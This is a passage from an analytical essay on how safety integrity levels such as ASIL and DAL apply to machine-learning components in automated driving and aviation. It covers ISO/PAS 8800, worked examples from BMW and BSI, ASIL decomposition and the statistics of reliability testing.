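Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) work through one hazard in full in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometers per hour while the driver looks away. They chose their numbers for clarity, so the figures below are not BMW's real ones.

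In their example, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the road. The car in front steers around it, and the automated car has to react. They assume that this happens once in 50 hours of driving, that a car that doesn't react always crashes, and that one such crash in ten is fatal. They allow this scenario one death per billion hours. If p is the chance that the system fails to react, then:

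0.02 × p × 1 × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁹, so p ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷

The system may therefore fail once in two million encounters. Separately, the engineers rate the hazard for ISO 26262 as severity S3, exposure E2 and controllability C3, which gives ASIL B. That level applies to the requirement to avoid the collision and to the requirements for everything that implements it, including three neural networks that track objects by radar, camera and lidar.

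The engineers now have both an ASIL and a failure probability, but they can't calculate either from the other because ISO 26262 has no table for converting between them. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 has such a table for its own levels, and Werling and colleagues would like a revised automotive standard to include one.

They also criticize ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. For Level 3 cars, they argue, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explains how to do that. BMW used its own statistical simulations instead. In the worked example, the first design would have caused about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours in this one scenario, more than seven times the assumed rate for human drivers in all scenarios combined. The engineers fixed this by limiting how much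 faster the car may travel than the neighboring lane. The ASIL did not reveal the problem, because a design can follow every ASIL B method and still have too high a risk.

### What varies with the level

ISO 26262 uses tables to rate each method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither for a given ASIL, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). For handling software errors, for example, graceful degradation is the only highly recommended mechanism at ASIL C. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended.

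Werling and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 does not distinguish between integrity levels in its methods for implementing an AI component. In their example, three networks feed a small conventional program, the voter, which brakes if at least two of them output a braking request.

| Part of the system | Main source of methods | Do the methods depend on the ASIL? |
|---|---|---|
| Voter software | ISO 26262 | Yes. At ASIL B they include static code analysis and tests of every statement and branch |
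| Hardware | ISO 26262 | Yes. A calculation of random failure rates is mandatory only above ASIL B |
| Design, data and testing of the networks | ISO/PAS 8800 | No |

Graded methods exist for the few lines of code that count the networks' votes, but not for the networks themselves, which make most of the errors.

The ASIL appears in a few places in the specification. Mickle and Nelson's slides show that the definition of an AI system includes, where applicable, the ASIL capability of its inputs. For example, the developer of a network that relies on a speed signal should know how carefully the speed sensor was developed. ISO's final draft shows that an annex also adapts Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262 to machine learning. Part 6 contains the graded software tables, but the annex is informative, so developers don't have to follow it.

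The specification also does not grade by technology. ISO acknowledges the classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which separate a readable decision tree from a large neural network, but does not use them explicitly.

ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 why it gives no detailed list. It says it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly (quoted in Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025, *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*). EASA faced the same problem and still wrote a list of about 130 rows, so the difference is partly a matter of regulatory preference. EASA could also limit the damage from a poor list by excluding the most dangerous uses, which ISO does not do.

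### An argument in place of a table

Developers must instead write an assurance argument explaining why their particular AI system is safe enough. The argument has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each of the smallest claims. Clause 8 covers how to structure and evaluate the argument, and most of the evidence comes from work done under later clauses.

Under Clause 9, the developer refines the safety requirements until engineers can build and test against them. Mickle and Nelson give an example in which the probability that a network misses a nearby pedestrian twice in a row must be below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Nobody can calculate that probability for every street and every pedestrian, so the developer replaces the requirement with two others. The quantitative one is that the network does not make this error in 100 million hours of driving, and the qualitative one is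 that the developer demonstrates sufficient diversity among the pedestrians.

Both halves are necessary, because a network could drive for years past adults in daylight without an error and still miss a child in a dark coat. But diversity is hard to judge, and the number of hours in this example is impractical. About 3 million error-free hours would support a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence. The example requires 33 times as many, which would take 1,000 cars about 33 years if each drove 3,000 hours a year.

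Clause 9 also requires developers to tell the engineers responsible for the surrounding system if the AI system meets a requirement in only part of its input space. Those engineers can then add a sensor, restrict the conditions in which the car operates, or change the requirement.

Clause 11 covers the data. The developer analyzes how a data set could fall short, why, and what harm could result. They then write requirements for the data and trace each one to a safety requirement. If the risk is failing to detect a child in a dark coat, the data requirement might be a minimum number of images of children at night.

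Clause 12 requires each test case to have a pass or fail criterion and the tests to cover the safety requirements within the stated input space. The developer tests the AI component alone, then the assembled AI system, and then checks that the allocated safety requirements hold once the system is in the vehicle.

Developers have to do all of this for both ASIL A and ASIL D. A proportionate developer would collect more data and set stricter thresholds at ASIL D, but would have to show in the argument how much is enough, because no table specifies it.

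### BSI's stop sign detector

BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example by Hawkins (2025), a safety researcher at the University of York. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* applies the specification to a network that finds road signs in video from a self-driving car. Hawkins covers only errors from functional insufficiencies and assumes that other work addresses hardware failures and faults in the computer.

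| Stage | Requirement or result for stop signs |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | At most a set number of missed signs per 1,000 miles |
| AI component | Detects the sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 meters |
| | Falsely detects a sign in no more than about 1% of frames |
| | Places the sign within 1.2 meters of its true position |
| Model performance | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Model robustness | The same precision across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscured signs and damaged signs |
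| Verification result | Precision of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 |

The vehicle requirement comes from a safety analysis in line with ISO 26262. Hawkins doesn't give the permitted number of misses, so suppose it is one per 1,000 miles and the car passes 50 stop signs in that distance. The system may then miss 2% of signs.

The next step counts video frames instead of signs. At 30 miles per hour, a car takes six seconds to cover 80 meters. A camera that records ten frames a second captures the sign 60 times in that distance, and the network must detect it in 57 of those frames on average. The program that makes the driving decisions can combine many frames, so it doesn't need a detection in every one. It also has to ignore isolated detections, because a false detection in 1% of frames would otherwise mean reacting to a stop sign that isn't there every ten seconds.

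Meeting the 95% requirement doesn't ensure that the car will rarely miss a sign. If the missed frames are scattered evenly, the car will practically never miss one. But a network would also meet the requirement if it detected 19 of every 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never detected the twentieth, perhaps because a tree covers half of it. That network misses 5% of signs, well above the 2% in our illustration. The argument therefore also needs evidence about how the misses are distributed.

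Mean average precision combines recall, precision and box overlap into one score, whereas EASA's landing example measures them separately. Hawkins notes that the developer must justify that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three requirements for the component. This could be difficult, because a network that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90 but misses twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows.

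The data requirements follow from the performance and robustness requirements. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera and contain only signs found on UK roads. Every label must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The data must also include an equal number of examples of each sign and every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The last of these is demanding because the listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, one image of each combination would take about 74,000 images, but the data set has only about 52,000. The data set also came from German roads, so the developers removed signs that don't exist in the UK. They merged several rare wildlife warnings into one class. There were too few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones, some from a generative AI model. People check a random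 sample of the synthetic images, but part of the evidence about rain depends on how realistically another network depicts it.

The developers then train many candidate models and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false signs. Another group creates the verification data and includes difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The selected model keeps its precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The robustness requirement includes dense fog, so the developers still have to show that a haze level of 0.5 is at least as bad as any fog the car will drive in. If it isn't, Hawkins suggests that the car might be restricted to lighter fog.

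The thresholds come from the permitted misses, the stopping distance and the design of the rest of the car, not from an ASIL. This makes them easier to question than values taken from a table. An assessor can ask why the distance is 80 meters and get an answer based on speed and braking.

### Sharing a requirement between two channels

ISO 26262 lets engineers meet one strict requirement with two less strict components. This is called ASIL decomposition. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the main combinations:

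| Original level | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |

If QM counts as zero and ASIL A to D count as one to four, the two levels in each pair add up to the original level. A car company might want to use this decomposition to put a neural network at QM or ASIL A and give most of the assurance burden to a conventional component.

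The components must be sufficiently independent, so that one fault can't disable both, and each must satisfy the original requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues explain that learned perception usually fails the second condition.

This is frustrating because testing sensors separately can take far fewer encounters than testing the whole system. In the engineers' example, three sensors miss a pedestrian in zero, one and two of 1,000 test encounters, respectively. Allowing for the limited data, the engineers estimate the chances of a miss at about one, two and three in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently and the car brakes when any two of them detect the pedestrian, the combined system misses about 1.1 in 100,000 pedestrians. Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters to support the same estimate.

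This redundancy makes the system much safer, but no single channel comes close to the 5 × 10⁻⁷ needed in the blocked-lane example. Developers can count the redundancy toward that numerical target, but they can't use it to lower the ASIL. Because no network meets the target alone, all three stay at ASIL B.

The strictness is partly justified because sensors often fail together. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background.

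Decomposition is more promising if one channel is conventional. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) conclude that a single channel based on neural networks cannot achieve a hazard rate low enough for driverless freight trains to meet safety integrity level 3, the second strictest on the scale used in rail. They propose adding a channel that uses conventional image processing and stopping the train if either channel reports an obstacle, but then a false alarm from either one also stops the train. In a car, needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, which is why BMW's design requires two votes.

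A conventional monitor can also take over the strict requirement. Skoglund and colleagues studied a network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate could cause overcharging and, at worst, a fire. A simple monitor checks the voltage and temperature and blocks the estimate when they leave the safe range. If this monitor could prevent the fire whatever the network did, it could be assigned the full ASIL, and the network could be rated QM.

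However, the network keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure mode. Skoglund and colleagues found several kinds of error that remain at least partly the network's responsibility, such as an estimate that sticks at a plausible value. They then corrupted individual bits of the network's inputs. Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors, while some temperature faults changed the input data most but the estimate least, so an engineer could not have predicted the effect from the size of the input error alone. They left testing the monitor for future work.

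Other researchers are more optimistic about decomposition. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a formally specified monitor as a clear path to it, even for functions at ASIL D. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which the car checks, while running, that its redundant subsystems are independent and diverse. Both approaches still need a second channel that can satisfy the requirement alone. A monitor can be that channel for battery temperature, but no simple program can reliably check for pedestrians, just as none can check for runways.

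The automotive rule is more permissive than EASA's, which forbids any reduction inside an AI/ML constituent, but for perception the two rules often have the same practical result.

### Harm from components rated QM

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a common and dangerous misunderstanding to think a QM component needs no safety work beyond ordinary quality management. All four work for the chipmaker Qualcomm.

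One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system has to recognize whether the car is on a motorway. If it mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway itself, it could offer hands-free driving. The driver could accept, and the car could then leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

Under ISO 26262, the paper rates severity at S2, exposure at E2 and controllability at C2, which gives QM. Under ISO 21448, the developer must still assess the remaining risk, however rarely the situation occurs, because severity and controllability are both above zero. The paper assumes that this risk is too high and derives a requirement to confirm the car's location with several kinds of sensor. Because this safety requirement is allocated to an AI system, ISO/PAS 8800 also applies.

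The example is constructed, and assuming that the risk is too high settles part of the question in advance. The paper doesn't report how often such errors happen or how many crashes they cause. The QM rating could also easily change, because a driver whose hands are off the wheel may react late, and raising controllability to C3 would give ASIL A.

An ASIL reflects the risk from a malfunction, but a network that misreads a road in poor light may not have malfunctioned. Werling and colleagues describe the same gap in a lane-keeping system. The driver can't control a violent steering movement, so a simple steering limiter gets ASIL D. The driver can usually correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the drift usually gets QM, and the perception software that causes it has no ASIL. The software's performance instead falls under ISO 21448, with a target such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000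 hours.

A company that used the ASIL alone to allocate its safety budget would examine the limiter closely and largely ignore the network. That may be reasonable while the driver pays attention, but the network's QM rating depends on that attention.

Grading by ASIL alone misses some dangerous components, but bringing them into scope doesn't determine how much evidence they need. ISO 21448 uses an acceptance criterion instead of a letter grade. Abbaspour and colleagues mention one undesired event per million kilometers as a possible target. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3 million kilometers without an event, which is a far more specific requirement than "QM" or "ASIL A." The target is useful only if the company can justify it.

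### Fixed objectives and constructed arguments

EASA and ISO give an auditor very different things to check. With EASA's table, the auditor can look up the assurance level, find the objectives that apply, and ask for the evidence for each. This makes it obvious if the developer never separated the test data from the training data. The auditor can also compare companies with similar products, because they have to show evidence for the same objectives.

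But a developer can satisfy many of the objectives with weak evidence. EASA asks for a generalization bound without specifying how tight it must be, so even a bound with a margin of 23 percentage points would qualify. The list can also omit an unforeseen hazard, so a developer can complete every row without examining that hazard.

An assurance argument is better suited to judging whether the evidence is enough. In the BSI example, an auditor can start with the missed signs per 1,000 miles and follow the reasoning down to the score of 0.90. A careful auditor has a good chance of noticing if a step fails, as it could when a network misses the same sign in every frame.

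The developer, however, chooses what to argue. They can define the input space to exclude conditions in which the network fails, such as fog, or set a threshold after seeing the model's results. They can also hide a weak assumption among hundreds of sound claims. Omissions are harder to spot in an argument than in a table, where missing evidence leaves an empty row.

Even honest arguments can contain inconsistent numbers. One requirement in the paper by Abbaspour and colleagues is that the perception system be right at least 99% of the time about whether the car is on a suitable road, and wrong no more than once in ten hours. Another is that it compute its confidence at least five times a second. If each computation counts as one classification, five a second adds up to 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors instead of one. The developer may have meant to count errors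 differently, but an auditor has to notice the discrepancy and ask.

ISO/PAS 8800 includes some protection against weak arguments. The final draft describes "assurance claim points," where the developer gives separate reasons to trust an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. It also calls for developers to re-evaluate the argument periodically while the cars are on the road. Companies have had little practice with these measures, which depend on skilled, independent reviewers. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve professionals and researchers and found that some knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it.

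The two approaches could be combined. Joyce and colleagues recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim solution for aerospace, where it could supply the reasoning that Holloway and Graydon found missing from DO-178C. Carmakers could adopt some of EASA's discipline by setting a short list of evidence that every argument must include at each ASIL. ISO considered a second part of the specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2: General requirements*, but has listed the proposal as abandoned (status code 00.98) since March 16, 2026.

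## Does a higher level make a learned component safer?

All of these schemes assume that more rigorous development leaves fewer dangerous errors. The assumption is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway argue that engineers know little about whether software safety standards work, and haven't agreed on what "work" would mean. They compare relying on such a standard to running an experiment in which developers build the software and find out later whether it was safe.

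### What testing alone can show

Measuring how often components at each level fail would settle the question. As in the shadow mode example, engineers need about 3/r failure-free hours to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below r per hour. This is because a component that fails at a constant rate r survives n hours with probability e^(−rn), which falls to about 5% when rn is 3.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Time for 1,000 test rigs (95%) |
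|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340 years |

The component also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails at exactly the target rate passes the 95% test only 5% of the time, while one that fails a tenth as often passes about 74% of the time. A single failure during the test raises the required test time to about 4.7/r hours. In practice the developer would fix the fault, and the hours on the old version would no longer count in full.

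A good test record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If engineers initially consider every failure rate equally likely, a component that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

Two papers from 1993 examined whether other methods could avoid this arithmetic. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the classical methods need impractically large amounts of testing. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, did not remove the need for that testing. Butler and Finelli also could not justify assuming that separately programmed versions of the same software fail independently. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini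 also considered combining such evidence with arguments from good engineering practice. They found that the combination raises the reliability engineers can claim, but not to the levels that the most critical systems need.

The conclusion is less pessimistic for modest reliability targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk where measurement is possible. Learned components at DAL C and D are good candidates for such measurement.

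### Aviation's record and its possible causes

Because testing can't verify the strictest targets, defenders of the levels often point to aviation's record. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reported that nobody had yet attributed an accident that destroyed an aircraft to software error, with more than 22,000 certified jets in service.

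Both papers predate the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In each crash, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The software met its requirements, which were unsafe.

Daniels found that in most recorded incidents, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in some unforeseen situation. Rushby likewise attributes essentially all flight software failures to bad requirements and none to programming errors. The extra objectives at higher assurance levels mostly check that a program satisfies its requirements, so they may be reducing a kind of error that is already rare. Extra rigor could be more useful for a learned component if it is applied to the data, which serve as the component's requirements.

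The record is also weak evidence that the standard caused the safety. Rushby lists other possible causes, including thorough accident investigation, slow changes in aircraft design, and a small number of experienced companies with a strong safety culture. Graydon and Holloway add that careful developers may both follow standards and build safe systems, without the standards making the systems safe. Several participants in the workshop behind their paper thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

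Even if Level A software never caused an accident, that would not show it is better than Level D software. Engineers assign Level D only where a failure would do little harm, so bad Level D software wouldn't cause many accidents either. A fair comparison has to count errors in the programs themselves.

### A comparison of Level A and Level B code

One published study comes close. In a 2003 article in CrossTalk, a US defense software journal, Andy German of the British defense company QinetiQ described what analysts found when they examined military aircraft software without running it. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and included flight control, engine control and anti-skid brakes. German reports no discernible difference between code developed to Level A and Level B, and surprising amounts of code at both levels that could never run. The article grew out of an earlier conference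 paper, German and Mooney's *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001).

The programming language made a much larger difference:

| Language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| C, worst program | 500 |
| C, average range | 26–167 |
| Ada, average | 25 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, average | 4 |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share holds for every language, a 100,000-line program would have about 4 safety-related anomalies in SPARK and between 26 and 167 in typical C. Choosing the language would then matter more than choosing between the two strictest levels.

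The null result has a serious flaw, however. Daniels (2019) says in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that he led one of the teams that did the analysis, on the C-130J transport aircraft. Because of time pressure, the analysts examined most of the code before anyone had tested it. He analyzed the worst C program, in which the code didn't match the design and the design didn't match the requirements.

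The two levels differ mainly in verification. Under the version of the standard then in force, Level A had 66 objectives and Level B had 65, and Level A required more independent checking. Analysts who looked at the code before those checks would have found no difference even if the checks worked perfectly. The study therefore doesn't show that Level A is useless, and its anomaly counts were also a loose proxy for danger.

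Daniels proposed a better experiment in 2014. One team would verify an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D. Another would verify it to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A, recording the defects found and the effort required at each step. This would measure what each level's checks catch, but not whether developers write better code when they know it will be verified to Level A.

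### How correctness could lead to reliability

Rushby points out a puzzle in the scheme itself. The safety targets are failure rates, but the objectives concern correctness, and higher levels simply require more evidence of it. His answer, building on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, is that the evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. If P(imperfect) is the probability that it isn't perfect, then in simplified form:

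P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and typically require enough random testing to show a failure probability below 10⁻³ each time a protection system has to act. If they accepted that careful development makes imperfection no more than 10% likely, testing to 10⁻² would support the same claim with a tenth of the tests. Aircraft certification, by contrast, gives no credit for the chance that imperfect software won't fail, so development assurance has to support the whole claim.

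Rushby doubts that Level A provides as much assurance as the targets imply. Software has contributed to several serious incidents, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours, so he suggests an overall failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Extensive testing of whole aircraft may already keep the second factor below 10⁻³. Level A would then need to reduce the probability of imperfection to only about one in 10,000, which is still impressive but far from one in a billion.

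Under this argument, higher levels could plausibly improve safety, although nobody has measured the probability of perfection at each level. The argument mostly fails for neural networks. A runway detector that scores 98% on its test set is certainly imperfect, so the first factor is 1 and the second alone has to meet the target. Reviews and better data may well lower the network's failure rate, but the developer has to demonstrate the result by testing, which again takes 3/r hours. A small network that developers can compare with a trusted table at every input is an exception.

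The argument works better for a simple monitor around the network. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor is imperfect. Even if an imperfect monitor missed every error, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour. This calculation doesn't assume that the network and monitor fail on different inputs, because a perfect monitor misses nothing. The rigor required at a high level then has a clear purpose, but it applies to the conventional monitor and helps only with tasks simple enough to monitor.

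### Why code coverage says little about a network

Testing a simple network on one photograph can achieve the full statement coverage that Level C requires, and can just as easily meet the stricter coverage criteria for Levels B and A.

The code for a simple network is a short loop. For each artificial neuron, it multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The only decision that depends on the image is whether the sum is negative. A single photograph will almost certainly produce positive sums in some neurons and negative sums in others, so it exercises both outcomes and shows that the decision's one condition affects the result.

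Rushby identifies three purposes that the Level A criterion serves in ordinary software:

| Purpose | In conventional code | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough testing | Tests exercise each condition | One image may be enough |
| Detailed requirements | Testers derive tests from requirements, so those need nearly as many branches as the code | Nobody writes a requirement for an individual neuron |
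| No hidden functions | Code that no test reaches gets attention | Unwanted behavior is in the weights, which every image uses |

Researchers have tried to fix this by counting neurons instead of statements. A test set has full neuron coverage if each neuron is active for at least one image. But a network with only 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons, so a test set can activate every neuron and still try almost none of the combinations. High coverage also doesn't show that the network's answers were right.

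Coverage of the operating conditions is more meaningful, because engineers can relate it to requirements, but it can be just as shallow. In EASA's landing example, with eight parameters in five bands each, there are 700 ways to pair a band of one parameter with a band of another, such as low sun with a steep approach. A few dozen well-chosen images could include all 700 pairs. They would leave out nearly all of the 390,000 combinations of all eight parameters, and one image of each pair can't show that the network is reliable under those conditions. A regulator who wanted a stricter version of this criterion at DAL C would have to specify how many parameters to combine and how many images each combination needs.

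### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned the MLEAP project to find practical ways of meeting its hardest objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis worked on it for two years and finished in May 2024. MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* describes experiments on three aviation tasks:

| Task | Input | Performance sought |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control instructions | Speech, including French and Chinese accents | At most 10% of words wrong |
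| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft | Images | 95% accuracy |
| Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft | A few numbers | Reproduces the existing lookup tables |

The first two targets are far from the failure rates in a safety assessment. At a 10% word error rate, a twelve-word instruction contains more than one wrong word on average. The consortium notes that a figure like 95% means little until someone knows how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed.

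#### Generalization bounds

The project tried several generalization bounds, first on small models and then on the aviation tasks. The bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with generalization, so a developer who used them to choose between models could pick the worse one.

A simple bound, not necessarily one that the project used, shows why size matters so much. If the developer stores a network in b bits, there are at most 2^b possible networks. With n independent training examples, 99% confidence and error rates between 0 and 1, the gap between training error and true error is at most:

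√((b·ln 2 + ln 200) / 2n)

A network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each takes 8,000 bits. With ten million examples drawn from a lookup table, the gap is at most 1.7 percentage points. An image network might have ten million weights and only 100,000 training images, and the formula then limits the gap to more than 1,600 percentage points, which is no guarantee because the gap can't exceed 100. Lowering that limit to 1.7 points would take about 100 billion images, because the data must grow in proportion to the number of weights.

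More sophisticated bounds are tighter because they exploit structure in the trained network. Developers can also use a separate test set, which gives a margin that doesn't depend on the number of weights. But even a margin of one or two percentage points is far too loose for an aviation target. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If any wrong output could cause a Major failure condition, the network could make only one error in 3.6 billion images to stay within 10⁻⁵ per hour. Generalization bounds can show that a model hasn't merely memorized its training data, but the rest of the system has to make dangerous outcomes rare.

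#### Data completeness

The consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and drew on more than 80 references. It tried the most promising methods on toy data, then larger data sets, then the aviation tasks. The methods helped with images and tables of numbers, but gave no useful results for numerical representations of speech.

Every method needed careful expert interpretation, and none could isolate even a subset of the factors. Two attempts to compensate for unbalanced data in the collision avoidance task also did not clearly improve generalization.

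Any graded scheme has this problem. EASA could ask for more complete data at a higher level, but two experts might reasonably disagree about which of two data sets was more complete. Until someone finds a better measure of completeness, it is easier to use the level to decide who checks the data than to decide how good the data must be.

#### Robustness

The project compared statistical tests, formal proofs and practical trials of robustness. Like EASA, it found that formal proofs are mostly local, except in some cases with few inputs.

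One formal method, abstract interpretation, takes a whole range of inputs and calculates the range of outputs the network could produce. The calculated range can be wider than the true one. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks each range separately doesn't account for the two values being equal, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the calculated range includes dangerous outputs that the network would never produce. More precise methods avoid some of these errors but take longer, which makes them hard to use on large networks.

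Most available tools were academic in 2024, although a few industrial ones were starting to appear, so the practical limits may have changed since then. The consortium recommends combining methods, but suggests that practical trials alone might be acceptable for low-criticality applications. This is one of the few concrete proposals for matching the type of evidence to the level.

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues list evidence that a learned component should have, including results on generalization, robustness and data quality. They don't specify how much evidence would be sufficient at each level of criticality, but planned to address this in a later revision.

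### More evidence as a filter

Testing a network doesn't change its weights, so it makes aircraft safer only if the developer then improves the network or somebody rejects it. Graydon and Holloway describe a view of certification as a series of filters, each catching some faults that the others miss. In that view, a higher level could help by letting fewer bad models through.

Suppose that half of the models that developers submit make a dangerous error on one input in 1,000, and the other half on one in 100. A regulator accepts a model only if it makes no dangerous errors on a set of independent test inputs.

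| Test inputs | Share of accepted models that are poor | Average dangerous errors per 1,000 inputs | Good models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.5 | 0% |
| 100 | 29% | 3.6 | 10% |
| 500 | 1% | 1.1 | 39% |

Models that pass the longer test are about five times safer than models accepted without a test, even though the test doesn't improve any of them. It also rejects many good models, so a regulator would have to decide whether the added safety is worth losing them.

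The test becomes much less effective at screening out poor models if developers can try again. A poor model has a 37% chance of passing the test with 100 inputs. If a developer trains five poor models, there is a 90% chance that at least one will pass and can be submitted. Keeping the test set away from developers and recording every attempt may therefore improve safety more than making the test longer.

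This suggests that a higher level can make learned components safer if it makes the filter stricter. EASA's objectives do this only in part, because the level doesn't set the size of the test. Two developers could meet the same objective at the same level, one with 100 test inputs and the other with 500.

### Box-ticking and pressure to classify low

A developer judged by a checklist has a reason to complete the checklist instead of looking for problems outside it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) warns that even the best process can produce seriously flawed software, and asks developers to make explicit claims about how their system will behave.

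Luettig and colleagues provide a small example. They built a lamp identifier following EASA's development process and achieved key objectives. They then tried an FAA-supported framework for assessing whether the intended behavior is right, whether the system implements it, and whether anything extra in the system could do harm. This helped them find several reasons to doubt their machine learning technology. One case can't show that arguments are generally better than lists, and arguments can become paperwork too. Rushby cites an independent review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

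Levels also give developers a reason to classify a component too low, because a lower level requires less work. For machine learning in aircraft, this incentive is probably strongest at the boundary between Major and Hazardous, because under EASA's current limit a component rated Hazardous cannot be approved. For example, a company with a nearly finished landing aid would have a strong incentive to believe that pilots will notice the aid's mistakes, since that would support a lower rating.

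The 737 MAX shows how much can depend on an assumption about how people will respond to a failure. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing's assessment rated unintended activation of the nose-down software as Major, assuming that pilots would recognize and counter it. In the accidents, the crews faced several alerts at once and didn't respond as assumed. An honest team can make the same mistake, so this doesn't prove that Boeing chose the rating to save work. But the mistake is harder to catch when everyone involved would prefer the lower rating.

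Oversight doesn't entirely remove the pressure. Rushby explains that the FAA delegates much of its software oversight to engineers it approves but the companies employ. These engineers know the systems better than outsiders would, but their employers benefit from a low level. It would be safer to have people outside the project set the severity before anyone knows how well the network performs, and to require a new assessment whenever the network's authority grows.

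The best argument for levels is that they put such judgments on record. If a company writes "Major, because the pilot will notice within three seconds," a regulator can ask for simulator results, and investigators can find the assumption after an accident. Regulators can also compare the company's evidence with a competitor's. Rushby credits standards with setting a solid minimum. Graydon and Holloway add that a standard may keep out incompetent developers, or give assessors enough leverage to insist on a safer design, even if its individual requirements are imperfect.

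A shared scale also makes it possible to run the missing experiment on whether a higher level makes a component safer. This would be easier with neural networks than with conventional software because neural networks make errors often enough to count. Researchers could give 20 teams the same runway images and computing budget, assign half to DAL C and half to DAL D, and score every network on simulated runways that no team had seen. With about 2,300 independent test cases per network, they could usually tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one. Differences between teams would add more uncertainty, so adding teams would help more than adding test images. The researchers should also record each team's hours, since DAL C networks might do better simply because their developers worked on them longer.

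## What does frontier AI oversight grade today?

Frontier AI developers sort their models into capability tiers, each of which triggers predetermined safeguards. If a new model could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent, its developer tightens the safeguards for all users, including those who only want help with a spreadsheet.

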